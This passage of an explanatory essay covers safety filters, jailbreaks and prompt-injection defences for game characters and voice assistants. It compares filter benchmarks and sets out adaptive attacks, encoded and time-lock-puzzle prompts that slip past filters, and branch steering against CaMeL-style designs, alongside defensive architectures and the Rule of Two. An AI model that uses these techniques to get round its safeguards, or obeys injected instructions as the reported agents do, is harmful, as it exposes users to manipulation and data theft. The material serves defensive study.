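| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Harmful replies | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 |
| Ministral 3B | Harmful replies | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.2 | Harmful replies | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 |
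| Lakera Guard | Jailbreaks | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 |
| Lakera Guard | Prompt injections | 95.6% | 14.4% | 0.21 |
| PIGuard | Prompt injections | 92.1% | 0.3% | 0.21 |

For plainly harmful requests and replies, a small specialised filter did as well as a large general model and was much faster, which makes it the better choice for speech. The cost depends more on how the operator runs the filter than on whether it is specialised or general. At the measured prices, checking 10 million replies a day would cost $9,500 with GPT-5.2 and $140 with Ministral 3B, both general models. Qwen3Guard, a specialised filter, would cost $860, or about $110 if the operator processed many replies together.

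The specialised filters did far worse on jailbreaks. Waibl and colleagues included harmless requests phrased with techniques that jailbreakers use, such as role-play, and counted any flag as an error. The specialised filters flagged a median of 50.4% of these requests, and the general models 14.2%. The researchers think that the specialised filters react to the form of an attack instead of its purpose. This may not matter much for a bank's chatbot, because few customers use role-play to ask about their balance. But a filter that flags half of all harmless role-play is useless in a game built around it.

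Newer general models mostly raised fewer false alarms without catching many more attacks. In the jailbreak tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 14.4% of the harmless text, down from 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, and caught only about one percentage point more of the attacks.

A filter that scored 0.0% could still have a true false positive rate of up to about 1%, because Waibl and colleagues used only 300 harmless examples for each of those two tests. A 1% rate produced the 99,900 wrong blocks a day in the example. They also left out borderline cases, attacks that develop over several turns, and real traffic. The test categories include weapons, hate speech, self-harm and sexual content, so a high score is little evidence that a filter would stop a character from criticizing a sponsor's car.

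Another comparison, *Safety-Flag* (2026), found much higher error rates. On average across its tests, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless ones. ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful items and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the harmless ones, while WildGuard missed 10.9% and wrongly flagged 13.1%. General-purpose models flagged 32.9% of the harmless items, although gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5.2 had flagged hardly any in Waibl and colleagues' tests of ordinary requests and replies. The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because the models and test items differ, but a published score may not hold for an operator's own conversations.

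Sellers don't always know how often their filters flag harmless text. *SITO* describes an audit, commissioned by an outside firm, of a filter for finding fraud and child abuse in messages. According to *SITO*, the seller admitted in its own description of the filter that nobody had measured this rate. An operator can measure it as Anthropic did, by running the filter silently on ordinary conversations for a few weeks and having people read a sample of what it would have blocked.

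## Why filtering alone has not been enough

An operator that has measured its filter's errors may decide to keep improving the filter until the errors hardly matter. The argument against relying on this has four premises:

1. Whether a reply is acceptable depends on its context, so nobody can list the unacceptable replies in advance.
2. Attackers change their methods when a filter stops them.
3. A model may understand text that its filter can't.
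4. A popular product has so many conversations that even very rare failures will happen.

If all four are true, an operator that has only a filter should expect failures. Whether those failures are acceptable depends on the product, since a rude game character does less damage than an assistant that unlocks the wrong door.

### A policy instead of a list

Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Shafi Goldwasser as saying that human values "seem to be a moving target". A game studio's standards also change. For example, a character's harmless joke about a plane crash may become appalling after a real crash.

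One objection is that an operator can write a policy and have a classifier apply it, instead of listing forbidden replies. According to *Reflect-Guard* (2026), Meta's Llama Guard treats moderation as an instruction-following task with customisable categories. A studio could therefore add "insults to a sponsor's products" without waiting for Meta to do so. Anthropic likewise produced the training examples for its classifiers from written rules. A classifier trained on thousands of good and bad Darth Vader lines could judge new ones that nobody foresaw, and the studio could change the policy at short notice.

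This answers the claim about lists well, but it leaves two difficulties. First, the people who write a policy may disagree about how it applies. Suppose two reviewers at the studio label the same set of Vader's lines and disagree on 10% of them. On each disputed line, a classifier can agree with only one reviewer, so its average agreement with the two can't exceed 95%, however well the studio trains it. The disputed lines are also the ones players most enjoy provoking.

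The other difficulty is that a classifier may lack information it needs. Meta's assistant Muse played a character called Vee, who was the performer Vanniall under another name. A classifier that read only Vee's latest line could not have detected this. An operator can give its classifier the earlier conversation, the player's age and other facts, although this adds some delay. The operator may not know other relevant facts, such as whether a small child is also in the room.

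Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, describe an extreme remedy in which the model can return only replies that the operator has approved in advance. This would work, but it would turn the product back into the scripted Alexa skill or dialogue tree that the language model replaced.

Context therefore matters much more for some systems than for others. It hardly matters for a parcel company's chatbot, which can refuse to discuss anything except parcels. A filter for a villain or comedian character will always make some mistakes, but we can't tell how many from the argument about context.

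### Attackers who adapt

Researchers usually test a defence on a fixed collection of known attacks, which doesn't show how well it resists attacks designed to beat it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. These attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

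Only four of the 12 defences are filters. Three change the prompt, for instance by marking text from outsiders or by repeating the user's request after it. Another three train the model on examples of attacks. The remaining two depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know, such as a word that the model should still be able to repeat after reading the suspicious text.

In all the attacks, the attacker repeatedly proposed a text, saw how the defended system responded, and varied the most promising attempts. In one automated version, the researchers trained a language model to attack by rewarding it for progress. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote variations on the best earlier attempts, with up to 800 tries for each task. In a third, the researchers used the target model's internal values to calculate small changes to the text, though they tried this against only one defence. They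 also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

Training on known attacks gave little protection against adaptive search. One model trained this way had allowed 2% of the standard attacks in its developers' tests, but the adaptive search succeeded against it 96% of the time and against another defence of this kind every time.

Nasr and colleagues tested the filters only against prompt injection. They used a simulated office in which an assistant sends emails, manages a calendar and reads text that an attacker has partly written. The table shows the results for an assistant running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attempts column excludes tasks on which the search never succeeded.

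| Filter | Standard attack succeeded | Adaptive search succeeded | Median attempts before first success | Score on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI's detector | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard blocked every standard attack and resisted the adaptive search better than the other filters, but the assistant's score on ordinary tasks fell by almost half. An operator that looked only at the standard attack would miss that drop. With GPT-5 Mini as the assistant's model, the standard attack never worked, even without a filter. The adaptive search worked 75% of the time without a filter and between 49% and 81% of the time with one.

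Many of the successful texts didn't look like attacks. Some resembled a routine notice that company policy required an extra step before the assistant could finish its task. Companies send real notices like this, so a filter that blocked them all would disrupt ordinary office work. Whether a notice is hostile depends on whether the company has such a policy. Combining several filters didn't stop the attacks either.

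#### Were the attackers too good?

Most people who talk to a game character or a smart speaker lack the skill and patience of these attackers. The automated search also received each filter's confidence score, which a member of the public would never see. The score makes an attack much easier because it shows whether a rejected attempt nearly got through.

The contest gives a better idea of what people can do without such help, and most of their submissions failed. Against Protect AI's detector, between 0% and 32.5% of submissions worked, depending on the assistant's model. Nasr and colleagues compared people with the automated search on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on each combination, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. But only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

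The contest can't show how much the filters helped, because participants chose how much effort to put into each challenge. For one model, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard and only 9.3% without it. The filter probably didn't make the attacks easier, and the two groups of submissions may have come from people of different ability.

An average user is far less dangerous than a 90% success rate suggests. But once one skilled person invents an attack, everyone else can copy it, as players could with the question that made Darth Vader swear. Copying is even easier in a prompt injection, because the attacker can send the same text to thousands of people who don't know they are taking part.

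When players post a clip of a new attack, the operator can also watch it and block the attack, but it has to act quickly. If 50 players a minute try the attack, an operator that blocks it within an hour will face 3,000 attempts, and one that takes a day will face 72,000. Published clips help operators whose attackers want an audience, but a burglar who finds a way to open windows through a voice assistant has no reason to publish it.

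Later tests show that adapting an attack to a filter can defeat it, though results differ on whether this works against every filter. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) tested Llama Guard 4 on 50 harmful prompts. The filter's accuracy was 91.7% under a standard attack and zero under one that took the defence into account. The paper's own defence also lost accuracy under the adapted attack. Such attacks need access to a model's internal values, which the user of a talking toy doesn't have. *SelfGrader* (2026) reports that its filter remained stable under several adaptive attacks, including one directed at the filter itself, but the filter's developers ran those tests.

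Anthropic's classifiers are the best counterexample. They held up well against paid attackers, but they guard against only a narrow danger. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. Those may be most of the attacks on a game character, whose players are mostly bored teenagers.

### Text that the model understands and the filter doesn't

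A filter has to run faster and use less computing power than the model it protects, especially in a voice product. Computer scientists have tried to prove that the resulting difference in ability always lets some attacks get past the filter.

#### Codes and harmless pieces

Glukhov and colleagues distinguish between filtering by form, such as checking for words on a list, and filtering by meaning. Their first argument against the latter concerns programs. Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computing, implies that no general method can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave acceptably. Language models can write programs, so no filter can correctly judge everything they might write. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because it assumes unlimited memory. The argument also has little relevance to a character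 who only chats.

Another argument against relying on filters is that a model can give a forbidden reply in code. A user who can decode the reply gets the same forbidden content, so a filter based on meaning should block the encoded version too. But the user could have agreed on any code with the model, and for every innocent sentence there is some code in which it stands for a forbidden one. Without access to the code, a filter can be certain of blocking all forbidden content only by blocking everything.

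This proof assumes that the model can carry out any encoding correctly, which real models often can't. It also applies only to filters that read the reply by itself. A filter that also reads the user's request might notice the encoding instructions, and Anthropic's newer classifiers check the request and reply together.

Filtering by form is vulnerable to what Glukhov and colleagues call mosaic prompting, in which a user asks for several harmless pieces in separate conversations and assembles them into something harmful. Even a character limited to two replies, such as "yes" and "no", could in principle reveal a hidden text, because a user can ask about it one binary digit at a time. At eight digits per letter, a five-letter word would take 40 questions.

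A mosaic attack splits a forbidden request into parts that each look harmless. Using one to get a swear word would be absurd, because the user must already know the word to want it. The same is true of much that a jailbreaker might try to get from a game character. Mosaic attacks are more worrying when an assistant can act. Turning off a camera and unlocking a door are both ordinary requests, but together they could let a burglar enter without being recorded.

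#### Puzzles that take too long to solve

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers a filter that reads the user's prompt but has less computing time than the model. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which locks a message so that anyone can open it, but only after a certain amount of computing.

One such puzzle starts with a number r. The solver squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, and ends with

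r^(2^t) mod n.

Here n is the product of two primes. Cryptographers believe that a solver who doesn't know the primes has to do the squarings one after another, so even using many computers at once wouldn't help much. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut.

If n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, squaring 2 ten times modulo 77 gives 16. The puzzle's maker knows that 77 = 7 × 11 and works out (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. Dividing 2^10 = 1,024 by 60 leaves a remainder of 4, so the answer is 2^4 = 16. Real puzzles use much larger primes and many more squarings.

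Ball and colleagues use the puzzle to hide a harmful request inside an innocent one:

1. The attacker makes a puzzle and encrypts the harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. With some further processing, the puzzle and the encrypted request look like a string of random digits.
2. A language model normally uses random numbers when it chooses among possible next words. The attacker has a model write an ordinary prompt, perhaps a request for a poem, but uses this string in place of the random numbers.
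3. The filter sees a normal request for a poem. It doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.
4. The target model works back from the words to the string, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it.

The theorem is that such an attack exists for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts and any filter that runs much faster than the model. It depends on time-lock puzzles being slow to solve, which nobody has proved but most cryptographers would accept.

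A larger reservation about the last step is that the target model has to look for hidden puzzles. The theorem proves that such a model could exist, not that Gemini or Claude is one. Ball and colleagues admit that their model may behave in a contrived way, but reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before. In 2016, a thief took more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had seemed theoretical. Ball and colleagues also have in mind an outside regulator who can't inspect a company's model and would want a filter that works on all models. A single model that looks for hidden puzzles would be enough to prevent that. This is less of a concern for a toymaker renting a well-known model.

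A second theorem covers filters that check replies. It holds even for a filter with more computing time than the model, but only when the harm is hard to recognise, as in a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. The later conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), repeats that output filters are "trivial to construct" if it is easy to tell whether a reply is harmful.

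The conference version also tests much simpler disguises. The researchers gave 1,097 jailbreak prompts to Llama Guard 2 and ShieldGemma, two small filters from 2024. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of the plain prompts and 66% to 88% of those written in codes such as Morse. ShieldGemma let through 79% of the plain prompts and 78% to 92% of the encoded ones. These figures count prompts that got past the filter, not harmful answers. An operator could also block anything that looks like a code, but the prompts in the theorem look like ordinary English.

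In August 2026, *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (Arntz, 2026) and *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (SC Media, 2026) reported that encrypted instructions had also got past safety checks in products in public use, xAI's Grok and Google's Gemini.

#### What this means for a swearing character

Very little of this theory applies to a game character that swears. A coded prompt might get past the filter on the player's words, but the character would still have to say the swear word aloud. The streamer wants thousands of people to understand it at once, which rules out a code that no filter could break. An output filter can therefore detect the word using only a word list and a check on how the words sound.

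In-jokes such as Vader's mention of "a Diddy party" are a partial exception, but in those cases the filter lacks a piece of knowledge, not computing power.

The codes are also harder to use by voice, because a player would have to read out a string of scrambled letters, which speech recognition might well garble. The theory is more relevant to an assistant that reads web pages and emails, especially if it can run programs that decode messages. An attacker targeting that kind of assistant needs only the model to understand the text, and would prefer that no person could.

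Ball and colleagues prove their theorems only for filters without access to the model's internal workings, and they conclude that safety requires such access. The probe in Anthropic's newest design has that access and might detect a hidden request once Claude had decoded it, but an operator that rents its model usually can't install such a probe.

### Rare failures at scale

Suppose a character gives an unacceptable reply in one turn out of 100,000, even with its filter on. A tester who talked to it for a month might never notice. If the public has a million turns with it in a day, the expected number of failures is

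1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10,

and if the turns are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 99.995%.

A second filter that caught 95% of what the first one misses would reduce the expected number of failures from ten a day to one every two days. The chance of at least one failure would be 39% on any given day and 97% over a week. To bring the expected number down to one a year, the second filter would need to catch about 99.97%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because filters with similar training often miss the same things.

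#### Are the turns independent?

The calculation treats every turn as equally risky and unrelated to the others. Neither is true, and the two errors have different effects.

Some questions are much riskier than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore give each question its own probability of failure, p₁, p₂ and so on. The chance of at least one failure in n independent turns is then

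1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If the average risk per turn stays the same, spreading it unevenly across turns can only raise the chance of at least one failure. In the extreme case, ten of the million turns contain a question that always makes the character fail, and the rest carry no risk. The expected number of failures is still ten, but at least one is now certain.

Failures that share a cause have the opposite effect. If a faulty update causes 1,000 failures on one day in a hundred and nothing goes wrong on the other 99, the average is again ten a day, but the chance of a failure on any particular day is only 1%. Over a year, though, the chance of at least one bad day is about 97%, and the operator would then have to explain 1,000 failures.

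Turns within a conversation are also related. Wolf and colleagues' theory of the two speakers suggests that a character that has misbehaved once is more likely to do so again, so ten failures may all come from two or three players. An operator that cares how many people hear something unpleasant should count conversations as well as turns.

The public's behaviour is probably the most serious violation of the independence assumption. Once a clip spreads, thousands of people ask the same risky question, and the failure rate the operator measured before launch no longer applies. The 99.995% figure is therefore too precise, but it is still safe to conclude that a popular product will have failures its testers never saw.

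Operators can prepare for rare failures better than they usually do. Jones and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, noticed that a question that seems safe may still get a bad answer once in every few thousand tries. They measured these small probabilities and used the highest ones to predict the risk across many more questions. When they used 900 questions about dangerous chemical and biological information to predict the risk at 90,000, their estimates were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time.

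A studio could borrow the idea by asking its character each risky question many times instead of once. But the forecasts assume that the public's questions resemble the test questions and that attackers don't adapt, and neither assumption holds for players who have just seen a clip.

### When a filter is enough

Filters can still be useful without being perfect. An operator might reasonably argue that a filter only has to make failures rare and mild, as long as the operator corrects them quickly. The argument from scale doesn't refute this, since ten rude remarks in a million turns might be tolerable.

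This seems right for many game characters. A swear word does little harm to a teenager who worked hard to make the character say it. Players publish the failures, so the operator learns of them at once and at no cost. Epic Games says it released a fix for Vader's swearing within half an hour. The company that owns a famous character may worry more about a slur in its villain's voice, but it can weigh that risk against the publicity. The argument is weaker when a player uses the character to imitate a real person, who may be harmed by the conversation without ever learning about it.

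A filter is enough to keep a parcel company's chatbot reasonably polite, but it doesn't prevent a polite, incorrect answer like the one Air Canada's chatbot gave. A stricter filter would only frustrate customers asking about refunds.

A toy for small children meets only the first condition, and perhaps not even that. Telling a five-year-old where to find matches is not a mild failure, and the manufacturer can't correct it quickly because it can't rely on five-year-olds to report it.

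Failures can do more harm when a voice assistant can act. Reading out a rude message does little damage, but opening a window could let in a burglar, and fixing the flaw the next morning would not undo the theft. Fixes can also be slow. Google did not confirm its second repair of Gemini until 89 days after SafeBreach's report. Such assistants need a failure rate far below ten in a million turns, and the evidence on adaptive attacks gives little reason to think that a filter alone can achieve it.

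## What companies do besides filtering

A voice assistant that reads messages aloud will sooner or later read a hostile one that its filter missed. The operator can still prevent any message from making the assistant open a window, for example, because the assistant acts through tool calls, which ordinary software can refuse. Speech is harder to contain because a character can insult somebody without a tool call. Operators have to limit speech in other ways, most of which make the conversation worse.

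### Keeping a stranger's text away from the controls

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. The paper describes six designs that follow this principle to some degree.

| Design | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
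|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside text | Change the content of a planned action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misjudged |
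| Dual model | One model plans and calls tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Corrupt what the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which ordinary software then runs | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's words before the model writes its reply | Influence the earlier step, such as a database search |

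An action selector can handle a command like "close the blinds", but it can't summarise a message, because that requires a model to read the message. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose assistant can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, and they advise companies to build assistants for particular jobs.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), combines the dual-model design with the code design. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL also labels each value with its source and who may read it. A policy then uses these labels to allow or deny each tool call.

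Suppose a user says "Read my messages, then close the blinds", and a stranger has sent her a message that tells the assistant to open a window. In an assistant built like CaMeL, the planning model would receive the transcript of her request and a description of the tools, but none of the messages. It would write a short program:

```
messages = get_unread_messages()
speak(messages)
set_blinds("closed")
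```

Ordinary software, called the interpreter, then runs the program:

1. It fetches the messages and labels them as coming from their senders. The planning model never sees them.
2. It passes them to the speech synthesiser, which reads out the stranger's instruction along with everything else. The user hears an odd message, but no model has read it.
3. It checks the last line against the policy. The word "closed" came from the user's request, so the policy allows the call and the blinds close.

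The program contains no call that opens a window, and the stranger can't add one. If the user had asked for a summary instead, a second model without tools would have read the messages and written it. The stranger could have corrupted that summary, perhaps by inventing a request from the user's manager, but couldn't have opened the window.

#### Requests that leave the choice to the message

The plan protects less when the user lets a message decide what happens. If the user asks the assistant to "close the blinds if Anna says she's on her way", the program has two branches, and anyone who can imitate Anna can choose which one runs. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They found it when they adapted CaMeL to assistants that operate a computer by looking at its screen. A fake cookie notice could make such an assistant follow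 a branch that the planner had written for real notices.

A request like "Do whatever Anna's message says" is worse. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) tested a similar request by asking CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions. With the policy checks off, the planning model twice wrote a program that could call any of the tools, depending on what the file said, so the attacker's text determined which tools were called.

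*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on requests ranging from fully specified to vague. Attacks succeeded far more often when the user named no action and deferred to the content. People tend to be brief when talking to a smart speaker, so operators should expect vague requests.

#### When one model instructs another

Products such as Alexa+ and Gemini divide their work among several components, which creates another gap. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The first agent fetched a list of job applicants from a database in which the researchers had planted an instruction. The second included a summary of the list in its request to the third, which was supposed to send the summary to a colleague. The third agent treated the whole request as trusted, so it also emailed the applicants'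 details to an outside address.

Such failures were rare in wider tests. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and 0.0% when the agents passed instructions and outside data through separate channels. Agents using separate channels completed fewer tasks, though the drop was modest with the strongest models.

The same gap could open between turns of a conversation. If the software gives the planning model everything said so far, including the messages read aloud, the stranger's text reaches the planner on the next turn. The software could instead give the planner only a label for each message, such as "message 2". The user could then say "reply to the second one", but for "reply to the one about dinner", the model without tools would have to find the right message.

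### What the protection costs

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in an office, a bank, a travel service and a workplace chat. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives CaMeL's original completion rate as 67%. The rate was lower in later tests. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. Garby and colleagues reran the banking tasks with the policy checks on. CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished and completed 18 of 48 harmless runs, about half as many as with the checks off.

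CaMeL also makes small models, which can run on a phone or speaker, complete far fewer tasks. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested it with 15 open models, most of them small. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, but the models completed 24.9% of harmless tasks, compared with 59.4% without a defence, and used over three times as many tokens. One model failed to produce a working program 68% of the time.

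In CapLite, Xu and colleagues' own design, the model lists the actions it will take before it reads anything, instead of writing a program. Ordinary software then allows an action only if the user's request states whom or what the action affects. No attack succeeded in the same number of attempts, and CapLite completed 28.1% of harmless tasks with less than a fifth of CaMeL's tokens. It has to ask the user whenever a name appears only in a message.

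These completion rates probably exaggerate the loss for a home assistant, since closing the blinds takes one step and AgentDojo's tasks often take several. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also argue that an email and calendar assistant rarely needs untrusted text to determine which actions it takes. Delay may matter more in a voice product. Tallam and Miller estimate that the second model could take more than ten seconds to check ten emails, based on response times for GPT-4, an older model. They suggest storing plans for common requests, which would suit a request like "read my messages".

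A less strict defence may be better where a failure does little harm. On newly written test cases in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 17.5% to 2.5% but completed only 27.5% of tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injections, let 7.5% of attacks succeed and completed 90% of tasks. PromptArmor alone would be a poor choice for a door lock, but it could suit an assistant that only plays music.

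CaMeL's guarantee also has gaps. Garby and colleagues point out that it marks a value as secret when a secret causes the program to change it, but not when a secret causes the program to leave it unchanged. Suppose a program changes a note from "home" to "away" only if the private calendar shows a holiday. An unchanged note reveals that there is no holiday, but it isn't marked as secret, so the policy would let the program send it to anyone. An attacker would need the planner to write such a program, so this is more a flaw in the guarantee than a ready-made attack.

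### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers a simpler test. Until somebody can reliably detect prompt injection, an assistant working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

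An assistant that reads a user's messages and then closes her blinds has all three, so the rule requires her approval or another reliable check. The operator could also let the assistant close the blinds first, then disable its controls before it reads the messages. Meta allows a session to switch between permitted combinations this way if the switch breaks the path of an attack.

The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but its third property includes actions as well as sending data. Whether an assistant passes depends largely on what the operator counts as a sensitive system. For example, an assistant that reads public web pages and controls a window passes if the operator considers the window harmless, even though opening it could let in a burglar.

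### Confirmation outside the model's output

When an assistant needs the user's approval for an action, the operator has to keep an attacker from writing the question. SafeBreach's attack on Gemini worked because the user's spoken "yes" answered a different question from the one in the system's record. Ordinary software can prevent this by building the question from the tool call and showing it on the user's phone, with a button that says "Open living-room window". The model's reply can't change the button, and saying "yes" in the conversation doesn't press it.

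A driver can't safely look at a confirmation button, and a cook may have to wash his hands before pressing it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect reviewing an action by voice to be much harder than on a desktop screen. An operator could hold such actions until the user picks up the phone, but then the product would no longer be hands-free for the requests that matter most.

People also stop reading confirmations. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers of its programming assistant were each asked to approve one clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

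Anthropic used these figures to justify replacing most approvals with that check, and a computer command is harder to judge than "open window". The percentages therefore don't apply to a smart speaker, but the decline is a good reason to ask for approval rarely. An operator could require approval for doors, windows and payments, but not for lamps.

Some actions need a control that doesn't depend on the assistant. OpenAI advises companies to keep authorisation controls that still work when an agent is mistaken or misaligned. A front door that opens only after someone enters a code on the lock meets that standard.

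### Why speech is harder to contain

These designs assume that the user is honest and that harm requires an action. Neither assumption held for the AI Darth Vader in Fortnite, where the player was the attacker and the harm was in the reply itself. Tallam and Miller note that CaMeL trusts the user's request and doesn't inspect the assistant's final reply. Xu and colleagues left 20 test cases out of their attack success rate because the attacker wanted only to insert a sentence into the final answer, which CapLite doesn't protect. Meta says that the Rule of Two doesn't cover misinformation in a reply.

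Context minimisation helps limit users' control over what a chatbot says. If a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a price and adds an instruction to offer a huge discount, the model turns the request into a database search. The software then deletes the customer's words, and the model writes its answer from the search results. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a stricter version for a chatbot about medicines, which would show only passages from the official leaflet. A user couldn't make this chatbot invent a warning, but could still manipulate which passages it found and so miss one.

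The reply then can't address anything the customer said beyond the search. That hardly matters when the customer wants a car price, but a Vader limited this way would have lost the reactions that made people want to talk to him.

### Lines that people write or review first

An operator can use a language model to understand the user but let it choose replies only from lines that writers have prepared. Alexa's custom skills are a released example of prewritten replies, though they use software older than large language models to match requests to actions.

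A fixed set of lines prevents the product from inventing a slur or a refund rule. It is also practical to review, since one person spending 15 seconds on each line could read 2,000 lines in a little over eight hours. But a harmless line, especially a short one such as "Yes, of course", can be an appalling answer to the wrong question. Writers can avoid lines that depend so heavily on the question, but the character will then rarely give a direct answer.

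A language model could also write the lines before release. Reviewing 20,000 of them at the same speed would take about 83 hours, or two working weeks. Because no player is waiting for a reply, the operator can use slow classifiers as well as human reviewers. This approach would preserve some of the exchanges that players enjoyed with Vader. Epic Games knows every outfit in Fortnite, so it could have prepared a remark about Goku's, but not a reply to a joke that a player had just made up.

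Limiting a chatbot to narrow topics is a weaker restriction, because the model still writes its own sentences. A furniture shop's chatbot might use a classifier to refuse anything that isn't about furniture. This would probably have prevented the poem that DPD's chatbot wrote, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a user can combine a permitted question and a forbidden one in the same request. Accepting only requests on an approved list is safer, but it turns away more customers with honest questions that nobody foresaw. Neither method corrects a wrong answer about a permitted subject.

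### Limiting who hears a failure, and for how long

Other measures leave the model free to write its own lines and reduce the number of people who hear the bad ones.

| Measure | What it can prevent | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Short sessions | Drift, and jailbreaks that need many turns | Long stories, and a character that remembers the user |
| Age limits | Harm to young children, if the limit keeps them out | Harmless conversations with those children too |
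| Staged release | A common failure reaching everybody at once | Conversation for people who have to wait |
| User reports | Repetition of a failure that somebody noticed | Some privacy, if the operator needs a log |
| Quick withdrawal | Further harm once the operator knows | The whole character, for everyone, until it returns |

Limiting session length wouldn't have stopped the streamer who got Darth Vader to swear with one question. Age limits work poorly on a kitchen speaker, which may not distinguish a parent's voice from a child's. User reports won't catch deliberate jailbreaks, because the user doesn't object to the result, and a five-year-old probably can't file one.

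In a staged release, the operator gives the product to a small group and expands the group only if the failures stay acceptable. Epic's experimental period for its character tool, Siri's waiting list and Google's early access for Gemini for Home all limited who could use the product at first. Suppose a product will eventually handle a million turns a day but handles only 10,000 a day in the first stage. During that stage, a failure that occurs once in 1,000 turns will appear about ten times a day, but one that occurs once in 100,000 will appear about once every ten days. A short first stage can therefore miss failures that will happen about ten times a day after the full release. The first users may also be more patient than the streamers who arrive later.

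Withdrawing a feature works best if the operator has prepared a replacement. A toy could use prewritten lines while the company investigates, so parents wouldn't have to explain to a child why it had stopped talking.

### Withholding open conversation or accepting failures

David C of the NCSC advises developers to consider not using a language model where they can't accept the remaining risk. California has taken a similarly cautious approach to chatbot speech by temporarily banning companion chatbots in toys.

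The Reason Foundation objected that the ban could also remove playful tutoring products. Epic showed more tolerance of failure when it corrected Vader and kept him available. Anthropic makes a related argument about its programming assistant. It admits that the assistant's automatic check doesn't eliminate risk, but compares the check with the approvals that people actually give.

That comparison is useful because the operator has to name the alternative. The alternative to a drive-through's voice system is employees who also get orders wrong, so occasional errors are tolerable. For a three-year-old's AI talking bear, the alternative is a bear with 2,000 reviewed lines, or one that doesn't talk. The child would lose some variety, but the parents would know what the bear could say.

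An AI tutor for a twelve-year-old is a harder case because prewritten lines can't respond to every mistake in her reasoning. Open conversation would give the tutor much of its value, but it would also expose her to failures she may not recognise. An operator could restrict the tutor to schoolwork, keep sessions short and let a parent read the conversations, but parental access would make some children less willing to ask questions.
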